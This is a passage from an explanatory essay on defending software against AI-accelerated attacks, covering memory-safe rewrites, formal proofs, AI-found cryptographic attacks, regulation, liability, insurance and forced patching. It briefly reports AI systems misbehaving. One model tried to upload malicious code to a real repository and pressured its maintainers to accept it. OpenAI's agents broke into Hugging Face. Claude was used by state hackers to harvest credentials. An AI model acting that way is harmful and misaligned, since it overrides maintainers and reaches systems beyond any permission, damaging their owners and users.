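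If the clinic's program were written in a memory-safe language such as Rust, it would reject the overlong surname or stop before the name could overwrite neighbouring memory. Rust's compiler also rejects most code that could cause the use-after-free errors so common in Firefox. The protection isn't complete, because programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections marked "unsafe". A program that stops can also cause an outage.

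The best field data come from Google's Android. Its developers began writing much of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, but left most of the old code alone. The number of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%. *Rust in Android* (2025) put that share below 20%. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and had caught it before release. It estimated that code in older languages had about 1,000 per million lines, roughly 5,000 times the rate in Rust.

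That ratio probably overstates Rust's advantage. The Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to search it, and Google didn't assign programs to languages at random. But those two factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The total fell even though much old code remained, apparently because code becomes safer with age. Google estimated that five-year-old code had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. But in 2026, AI models found flaws in Firefox and OpenBSD that were fifteen to twenty-seven years old. Some old code may have looked safe only because nobody had searched it well, which weakens the argument for leaving it alone.

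### Rewriting old programs

AI could make it affordable to replace the old code instead. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used AI to port 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. A person carefully reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about 33 working weeks to read the result.

The speed makes rewriting other old programs look feasible, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain. Even an accurate translation copies the old program's logic errors, and any mistakes in translation add new ones. A translation that relies on many unsafe sections may also keep some memory errors. Tests can show that the new program behaves like the old one only in the cases somebody thought to test, and attackers look for the others. To measure the gain in security, researchers would have to search both versions equally hard for vulnerabilities, compare what they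 found, and then watch the new version in use for a year or two.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what it should do. A small example is a bank transfer that takes an amount x from one account and adds it to another. If the accounts hold a and b beforehand, they hold a − x and b + x afterwards, and

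(a − x) + (b + x) = a + b.

So no transfer can ever create or destroy money. The proof covers every possible amount, including minus £500. But a thief who "sends" you minus £500 takes £500 out of your account, and the total is still unchanged. The proof is correct, but nobody had specified everything the bank wanted. The bank can add a rule that the amount must be positive. It then needs another rule that only an account's owner may send money from it, and another about how the owner proves who she is.

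In practice, proofs that software is correct have worked well within their limits. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) fed random programs to compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions. They found more than 325 bugs, but none in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. These came from wrong assumptions about the software around the verified part, and from errors in the specifications and the checking tools.

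Proofs have remained rare because they take so much work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the verification of an operating-system core of 8,700 lines, which took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At the same rate, a program as long as Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years. AI could reduce this work more safely than it can automate patching, because a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof and rejects any faulty proof, whoever wrote it. People would still have to write the specification, and the bank example suggests that they will forget things.

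### Ways in that need no bug

Attackers with stolen passwords can get into software that has no flaws. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations in which Chinese state hackers had Claude collect user names and passwords, then used the valid ones to steal data. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. According to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*, Claude did 80–90% of the work.

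AI also helps attackers deceive employees. UNIAN, citing Microsoft, reports that 54% of recipients click on links in AI-written phishing messages, and that AI makes such fraud 4.5 times as effective. That implies a click rate of about 12% for human-written messages. If an attacker writes to five employees who decide independently, using AI raises the chance that at least one clicks from 47% to 98%. A click is often the first step towards a stolen password.

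Owners can make well-written software insecure by choosing bad settings, as the French shops did with their refrigeration controllers. Somebody can also add harmful code on purpose. In 2024 a programmer noticed that logins on his computer took half a second too long, and found a hidden way in through XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. Whoever put it there had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. AI agents could try this on many projects at once. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to upload malicious code to a real software repository and pressured its human maintainers to accept it. Rust would not prevent such an attack, because malicious code can be memory-safe.

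Hardware flaws can also make correct software insecure. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next. A malicious program could use them to read another program's secrets, even if that program had no bugs. Software updates reduced the danger but made computers somewhat slower, and fully fixing some variants required new chips.

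### Altman's doubts about patching

In October 2026, Sam Altman said he no longer expected to patch every bug. One reason, according to the Center for AI Safety, was that AI might find flaws that defenders don't normally consider, including some in hardware. Mondo's *Gore je nego što možete da zamislite* reports that he was speaking at Stanford's business school and gave other reasons too. Models kept improving, he said, while most organisations fixed the flaws that AI had already found and then carried on as before. He wanted to use the same technology for a new kind of "defensive shield".

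Nobody has ever patched every bug in a large program, so Altman's claim is literally true. But security depends on whether attackers can find and use the bugs that remain, and Android's record suggests that developers can greatly reduce a whole class of them. His doubts are more convincing for processors and for old devices that nobody can update.

Altman's company sells the technology he recommends, and he did not describe the shield in detail. Schneier's essay describes one possible version, in which AI inspects everything sent to an old program and blocks attacks before they reach it. This could protect a machine that nobody can patch. But the filter would have to detect previously unknown attacks without blocking legitimate traffic. In the PHP emergency, supposed signs of the new attack mostly matched a different one.

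### When the cryptography is weak

Software also relies on mathematics that its programmers didn't invent, such as encryption methods. If a method is weak, every correct implementation of it is weak too, and the software's owners can't patch the problem until cryptographers agree on a replacement.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a way to break encryption across the internet. Anthropic published a much narrower result on 30 November. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models had produced a new attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These are American standards designed to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on secret keys and ML-DSA to sign messages and files.

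Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current security. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes its announcement as saying that, for real key sizes, the method is "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist". It is faster only for much larger keys. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* describes its running time as quasi-polynomial under certain conditions, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential. To illustrate the difference with invented formulas, an old attack on a key of size n might take 2^(0.3n) steps, and a new one 2^((log₂ n)³).

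| Key size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2^300 | 2^990 |
| 7,000 | 2^2,100 | 2^2,084 |
| 100,000 | 2^30,000 | 2^4,582 |

At a size of 1,000, the new attack is far too slow to be useful. It is about as fast as the old one at 7,000 and much faster at larger sizes, but even there it takes more steps than anyone could carry out.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, checked the real attack. Root.cz reports that the panel estimates even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards. That number has 302 digits, while a machine that had performed a billion billion operations a second since the beginning of the universe would have completed a number of operations with only 36 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives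 the same figure for quantum bits instead of operations, which is just as unachievable.

The result still matters for the long term. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether improvements could ever threaten the standards. Longer keys might add much less security than engineers had assumed. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind both standards, than in a less efficient type without the extra structure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist in the review group, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it trustworthy.

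In April 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattices, and other experts needed eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic's researchers reduced the risk of a similar error by putting their main claims into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, points out that a verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security consequences people draw from it.

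The same limit applies to proofs that a standard is secure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), which is critical of ML-KEM, notes that the theorem connecting the scheme to a hard mathematical problem is "non-tight", meaning it does not rule out that breaking the scheme is considerably easier than solving the problem.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had developed an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* says HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. No production system depended on HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. Anthropic also reported a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Claude took about a week to develop that attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure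 it was correct.

Breaking a signature scheme already in use would be much worse. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* explains that an attacker with a powerful quantum computer could forge login credentials and use software updates to run malicious code. Computers check signatures to tell genuine updates from fake ones, so the attack would undermine patching.

The review group therefore recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme independently had a 2% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.04%. The group also wants systems in which engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the group advises organisations to keep moving to the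 new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The magazine also quotes an expert who says attackers very rarely target cryptography itself, and target its implementation instead.

### Limiting what a break-in can do

If some attackers will always get in, systems should be designed to limit what they can reach. The clinic's booking program has to add appointments, but its database account may also have permission to read and delete every medical record. If the clinic removes those permissions, an attacker who takes over the booking program gets a list of appointments instead of the records. AI assistants need the same limits. The Binance thieves used one of the company's own AI tools to reach more computers.

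Isolation puts barriers between the parts of a system. DARPA tested this on an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran the verified seL4 core, giving a team of hackers control of a part that ran the camera. They could not get from there to the flight controls. A proof may be worth the effort here, because a few thousand verified lines of code can contain the damage from millions of unverified ones.

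Barriers that only make an attack tedious are less reliable against AI agents. Suppose a network has three such barriers, and each stops 90% of the attackers who reach it. One attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. If AI agents persist long enough to get past each barrier half the time, one in eight gets through. So AI gives defenders a reason to choose a few barriers that are very hard to cross rather than many that are only tedious.

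Rebuilding is the third protection. A company that replaces its servers every night with clean copies removes any intruder hiding on them. The intruder will soon be back unless the company also fixes the way in and changes any stolen passwords. Nightly rebuilding would be too slow to stop an attack like the PaperCut campaign, but it would hinder an attacker who spends months preparing. It should also let the company recover faster from a destructive attack than Maersk did.

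In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company that sells containment products, said containment determines whether a break-in becomes "an incident or a catastrophe".

### How long would replacement take?

The move to post-quantum cryptography gives some idea of how long it takes to replace widely used software, because organisations must find and replace a component that is built into almost everything. Cloudflare made post-quantum encryption the default in 2022. heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* reports that the company will convert its login and identity checks in stages until 2029. In ADMIN Magazine's *Cloudflare Resets Post-Quantum Roadmap to 2029* (2026), a Cloudflare researcher says such work takes years because of long chains of dependencies and outside suppliers.

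| What has to change | Basis for the estimate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The main source of flaws in an actively developed system | Android's memory errors, 2019 to 2024 | About 5 years |
| Cryptography at a skilled company that runs its own network | Cloudflare, 2022 to 2029 | 7 years |
| Cryptography in US government agencies | Deadlines MeriTalk reports, from a June 2026 memo | 4 to 5 years for the most important systems, 9 for the rest |
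| Industrial equipment | An assumed working life of 20 years, replaced evenly | 10 years for half, 20 for all |

AI can shorten the programming part of this work. If a replacement takes five years, two of them for programming, making the programming ten times faster saves less than two years. Testing, certification and physical installation would still take the other three. So, optimistically, actively maintained software could become much harder to attack by the early 2030s, while a good deal of older industrial equipment would remain in use into the 2040s.

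Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them. A country that had replaced 90% of its vulnerable systems might therefore see attacks fall by much less than 90%, especially if the remaining 10% included the systems that run its water pumps.

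## What can governments, vendors and insurers do?

Insecure software stays in use partly because the people who could replace it don't pay for all the harm it causes. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of such events, put the damage at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. It expected the carmaker to bear more than half of it. Much of the rest fell on suppliers and dealers, who had no say in how the company protected its network.

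Software makers have the same weak incentive. Suppose the maker of the clinics' booking program could spend $100,000 a year checking its code, which would prevent break-ins that cost the clinics $1 million. If those break-ins would cost the maker only $50,000 in lost sales, it earns more by skipping the checks. The clinics can't easily choose a safer product because they can't see which one is safer. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

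Whether a company has to pay for security failures can affect how well it protects people. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore compared how banks handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless the bank could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could more easily refuse. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and became careless.

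### Duties on makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on anyone who sells connected products or software in the EU, from baby monitors to computer programs. The first duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is to report flaws that attackers are already using and severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

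- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem;
- a fuller notice within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the second notice.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a single website for these reports. The maker sends its report to one national response team, which passes it to teams in the other countries where the product is sold. The maker must also warn affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. This warning may be the most useful requirement, since a clinic that knows about an attack can disconnect its server before a patch exists.

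The PHP emergency came less than six weeks after the reporting duty began, but the duty would not have made the fix arrive sooner. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that a maker only has to report a zero-day when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. Nobody had that evidence for most of the 71 days that PHP's developers spent on the fix. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the duty doesn't cover the organisations that look after open-source projects until December 2027. The duty did apply to companies such as Check Point once they knew that intruders were exploiting their products.

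This narrow duty has an advantage over China's rule, which also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. European governments collect a much shorter list, and each flaw on it is already known to at least one attacker. A leak could still give details of a flaw to many more attackers. If 28 agencies receive a report and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is 13%. A national team can delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. The duty also gives makers a reason not to look hard for attacks, because the 24-hour deadline starts only when they become aware of one.

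The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. They must give their products secure default settings and normally supply security updates for at least five years. They must also test their products regularly, so they can't avoid the ban on known flaws by never looking for them. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules address the causes of several failures in 2026, including devices that no longer receive updates.

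The rules' main weakness is that they mostly exclude products sold before that date, unless the maker substantially changes them. If routers last ten years and owners replace them at an even rate, half of those in use at the end of 2032 will predate the rules. The main cost falls on small makers, who must test and document their products and maintain them for years. Some will raise prices or leave the European market.

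### Making careless companies pay

Liability lets victims recover their losses instead of relying on inspectors. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of negligence that courts and economists still use. A company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, or

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of causing $5 million in damage, so that P × L is $100,000. If only a $200,000 audit could have found it, skipping the audit was reasonable. If an AI search costing $20,000 would have found it, about what Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD search, skipping the search was careless. Cheap discovery therefore strengthens the case for liability, and each better model raises the standard that makers have to meet.

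But software licences usually limit what customers can claim. After the 2024 outage, Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it put at more than $500 million, and CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at far less. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable. The EU has gone further in its revised Product Liability Directive, which countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes companies liable for defective software, including software that is unsafe because the maker failed to supply security updates. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a supermarket couldn't use it to claim for spoiled food.

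AI developers also impose risks on others. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, the companies that run or offer their models, and users to secure the systems they control. Whether they should also have to compensate the people those systems harm is a separate question. There is a fairly simple case for making OpenAI pay for the damage its own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The case for making a developer pay is much weaker when a criminal has downloaded and retrained its model, because the developer had no control over that copy and the criminal probably had several other models to choose from.

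### Minimum standards for essential services

A minimum standard can require a water company to remove default passwords, keep its controllers off the public internet and practise operating manually. These steps would have addressed the weaknesses that France's cybersecurity agency blamed for the refrigeration attacks, and none requires finding new flaws.

Deadlines seem to speed up patching. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers are using and orders civilian federal agencies to fix them by set dates. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Some of this difference would exist without deadlines, because people hurry to fix flaws that are under attack. *Patch Tuesday la AI* (Gibson and Laporte, 2026) reports that CISA announced new patching requirements in June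 2026 in response to AI-driven attacks.

Small utilities are harder to regulate because they have little money. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Three states sued, water industry groups joined them, and the agency withdrew the requirement in October. Less than three years later, attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems, though nobody has shown that inspections would have prevented the attacks. An order also doesn't give a town with five water workers the staff to carry it out. Standards for small utilities therefore need to come with money or staff, and an industry letter published by OpenAI asks for both.

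### Paying the people who repair shared code

Fines and lawsuits work badly against open-source volunteers, who earn nothing from most of their users and can stop working on the software. Governments and companies can pay for the repairs instead. When a team is almost overwhelmed, a small increase in capacity can greatly shorten delays. In the simple queue described earlier, a team that can repair 50 flaws a week and receives 49 takes a week on average to finish each one. If one more engineer raises its capacity to 55, the average falls to just over a day.

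OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw, is the best precedent for funding open-source security. Before the flaw became public in 2014, the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies then paid for full-time developers and an audit, and Walden (2020) found that the project's code and working practices improved substantially. The money may not explain all of the improvement, because Heartbleed also attracted volunteers and the study had no control group.

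The Patch the Planet programme pays engineers to fix software flaws, but in 2026 they still can't keep up with discovery. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the programme had 1,995 findings in 68 projects. Its engineers had written 679 patches, and maintainers had accepted 466. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that maintainers had already accepted and found that they had introduced 21 new problems, of which 16 affected how the software worked and none weakened a security protection. Funding for repairs therefore needs to cover testing too.

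OpenAI's $1 billion of subsidised access helps projects that can't find their own flaws, but PHP's developers already had more reports than they could easily handle. More staff would not necessarily have ended their disagreement about how to repair the flaw, although a paid security lead with the authority to choose the repair might have.

### Why insurers reward care, and why they leave

An insurer can charge less to a company that keeps offline backups and uses strong login checks, or refuse to cover one that doesn't. It can do this at the next renewal, usually within a year, without waiting for a new law. The British government says organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to join the scheme, so the controls probably cause only part of the difference.

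Shared failures make this business much more expensive. Suppose one insurer covers the 100 companies from earlier. Each company has a 5% chance a year of losing $1 million, and the insurer's investors want a 10% return on any money it holds beyond the average claims.

| | Independent failures | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Money needed to survive a bad year | $11 million | $100 million |
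| Cost of holding the extra money | $0.6 million | $9.5 million |
| Price per company | $56,000 | $145,000 |

If the companies depend on the same program, each has to pay more than twice as much for insurance, even though its average loss is the same. Many would go without cover at that price. The insurer can keep the price down by excluding the largest shared events, but those cause the losses that companies can least afford.

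Insurers have already begun to limit their cover for state-backed attacks. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers argued that an attack by Russia's military was an act of war, which the policies excluded. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A company's payout could therefore depend on who carried out an attack, which investigators may be unable to determine.

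Insurers were still selling cyber cover in 2025, and the broker Marsh reported that it became cheaper that year. Prices from before October 2026 are a poor guide to how insurers will respond to that month's attacks. January 2027 will be a better test, because many insurers will then renegotiate the reinsurance that covers their own largest losses. New exclusions are a bigger concern for companies than a moderate rise in price.

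If insurers withdraw, governments can cover the largest losses. The United States did this for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, when private cover became scarce. Jaguar Land Rover had reportedly not bought cyber insurance before it was attacked, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help its suppliers. Other companies may now skip insurance and expect a rescue. A government scheme agreed beforehand could avoid this by covering only companies that buy ordinary insurance and meet basic standards.

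### Warning the right people first

Software makers and AI companies can also prepare for the next shared flaw. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed on the day PHP released its fix. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI look for ways around it. They then tell the distributors and hosting companies that need time to prepare, and then governments. More operators hear about the flaw once the plans are settled, and after the release the group helps owners install the fix.

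Early warning saves time but makes secrecy harder. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc said his company heard on a Friday only that something was coming in PHP, and found the flaw itself that night by simply asking an advanced AI model to look for serious vulnerabilities (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *The Hackening*). Anyone who has a similar model and knows which program is affected may be able to do the same, so the second and third stages should last hours or days, not weeks.

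### Should governments repair other people's servers?

After the PHP release, Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps repair other people's servers, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI is more cautious in its own plan, asking whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems they own or manage but can no longer log in to. It also imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that either alerts owners or patches their systems.

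Scanning for vulnerable systems and alerting their owners is easier to justify. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) describes a test in which researchers warned one group of server operators and withheld the warning from another. About a week later, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. Warnings therefore help, but most of the operators who received one still had not patched by then.

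The closest precedent for going further is an FBI operation in 2021. Hackers had used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, to leave hidden entrances called web shells on thousands of servers. Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, but patching a server doesn't remove an entrance that is already there. On 9 April a federal court in Texas authorised the FBI to enter hundreds of American servers without first asking the owners. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, made the server delete it, and tried to tell the owners afterwards. It didn't install Microsoft's patch or look for other malicious software.

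Brockman's idea would go much further than this, because a patch changes a program that the owner relies on, while the FBI deleted a file that no owner wanted. The FBI also dealt with only hundreds of servers. Censys counted 32.5 million vulnerable PHP services a week after the fix, and an automatic repair that broke one in a thousand of those would cause 32,500 failures. Finland's state IT provider said restoring services after the PHP updates could take days or weeks because of the testing needed, according to Prothom Alo's *PHP flaws prompt millions of hacking attempts amid rush to patch vulnerabilities*.

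The repair may still be worth the risk for an ordinary website. Suppose an unpatched clinic server has a 10% chance of a break-in costing $50,000, and a forced patch has a 2% chance of an outage costing $10,000. The patch causes an expected loss of $200 and prevents one of $5,000. If the same server also controls equipment whose failure would cost $5 million, the expected loss from patching rises to $100,000, and the government should not force the patch. The owner may know which kind of server it is, but an official scanning from outside usually doesn't. That gives the government a practical reason to ask for consent, in addition to the owner's right to decide.

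The risk of abuse is harder to measure. A government that can enter a server to repair it can also copy the data stored there, and it has to keep a working exploit to get in. If the server is abroad, the repair could look like an attack. Repairs may also come too late, since the FBI got its warrant 38 days after Microsoft's patch, while attackers can now act within hours.

Owners can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing to emergency updates in advance. In March 2023 the makers of WooCommerce Payments, a shop plugin with more than 500,000 installations, worked with WordPress to push a fix to vulnerable sites automatically. Governments could require hosting companies and device makers to offer such updates by default, with a way to opt out. Forced repair would then be a last resort for servers that are already being used to attack others and whose owners don't respond. It should require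 court approval, a published record of every change and a way to claim compensation for damage.

### Help when too many victims need it

A public office that knows which response firms have room could direct victims to them, and could put a hospital ahead of a clothes shop. In October, some firms turned victims away, while others, such as Sophos and Huntress, handled no more incidents than a year earlier. Suppose two firms can each take ten cases a week, and one receives thirteen while the other receives six. Without coordination, the first turns away three victims even though the second has room for four more.

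Japan is creating new public cybersecurity teams. After a wave of data breaches, the government announced a 10 billion yen ($63 million) package on 6 November, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). A "cyber rescue team" of public and private experts will give companies initial help after an attack, and another team will help vulnerable companies improve their defences. The economy ministry planned to set up a third team by the end of November to use AI to look for weaknesses. The package is about 80 yen per resident, so it can't pay for help on a large scale.

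Japan has also given its authorities power to act against attackers' computers. A law in force since 1 October lets them monitor communications and gain remote access to servers, according to ABC Color's *La primera ministra de Japón ordena revisar la ley de ciberseguridad* (2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said her government would keep "access and neutralization measures" among its options, as Jiji Press' *Takaichi Says Active Cyber Defense Will Be Used Strategically* reports. These measures target servers that hackers use, so the law doesn't give the authorities general permission to patch Japanese companies' systems.

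Public teams add capacity only if they bring in people who weren't already doing this work. If a government hires ten specialists from the security firm Sygnia, the total number of specialists stays the same. Volunteer reserves, such as Estonia's Cyber Defence League, partly avoid this problem by training people who have other jobs. But a volunteer's employer may need her at the same time as the reserve does, because a flaw in shared software can affect both her employer and the organizations the reserve is helping.

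### Poorer countries and criminal gangs

Countries with few security specialists need the most help. In 2022 a ransomware gang disabled so many Costa Rican government systems that the president declared a national emergency, and the United States later gave $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. Such aid also protects donors, because attackers use hijacked computers in one country to attack others. Free access to an AI model does little for a ministry with nobody to check the model's findings. Regional teams shared by several small countries would probably help more, but they need years of steady funding, and donors tend to pay after a crisis.

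Police can make attacks less profitable even if they can't prevent break-ins. In the earlier example with $50 attempts, a gang needed at least $4,000 from each paying victim, including $3,000 to cover the cost of collecting. If arrests and seizures raise that cost to $10,000, the minimum becomes $11,000, and a dental practice that could pay only $10,000 is no longer worth attacking. Some evidence suggests this works. Ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, according to Chainalysis, after police from several countries took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. Other causes probably contributed, including better backups. The effect may also be temporary. Police dismantled the criminal network Emotet in January 2021, but it returned that November.

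### What could help soonest

The times below are estimates, apart from the date in the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rank by speed | Measure | When it could start to help | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanning and warning owners | Days | Owners who don't know they are exposed |
| 2 | Sharing response teams | Weeks | Slow recovery when many victims need help |
| 3 | Court-approved removal of intruders' tools | Weeks | Hijacked servers that nobody looks after |
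| 4 | Paying open-source engineers | Months | Slow checking and repair of shared code |
| 5 | Police action against gangs | Months, after long investigations | Extortion and theft for profit |
| 6 | Conditions in insurance policies | About a year | Missing backups and weak login checks |
| 7 | Regional teams for poorer countries | One to two years | Countries with too few specialists |
| 8 | Funded standards for infrastructure | One to three years | Exposed pumps, power equipment and controllers |
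| 9 | The Act's main duties | December 2027, with most of the benefit in the 2030s | Insecure new products |
| 10 | Wider liability | Several years | Makers who skip cheap checks |

Paying open-source engineers gives the most protection for the money, because one repair can protect millions of users. At $200,000 each, ten full-time engineers would cost $2 million a year, so Japan's $63 million would pay them for about thirty years. But their patches can't help an old pump controller whose maker has gone out of business. Exposed equipment in water and power systems will take years to replace, so governments should start paying now to disconnect it and train people to run it by hand.
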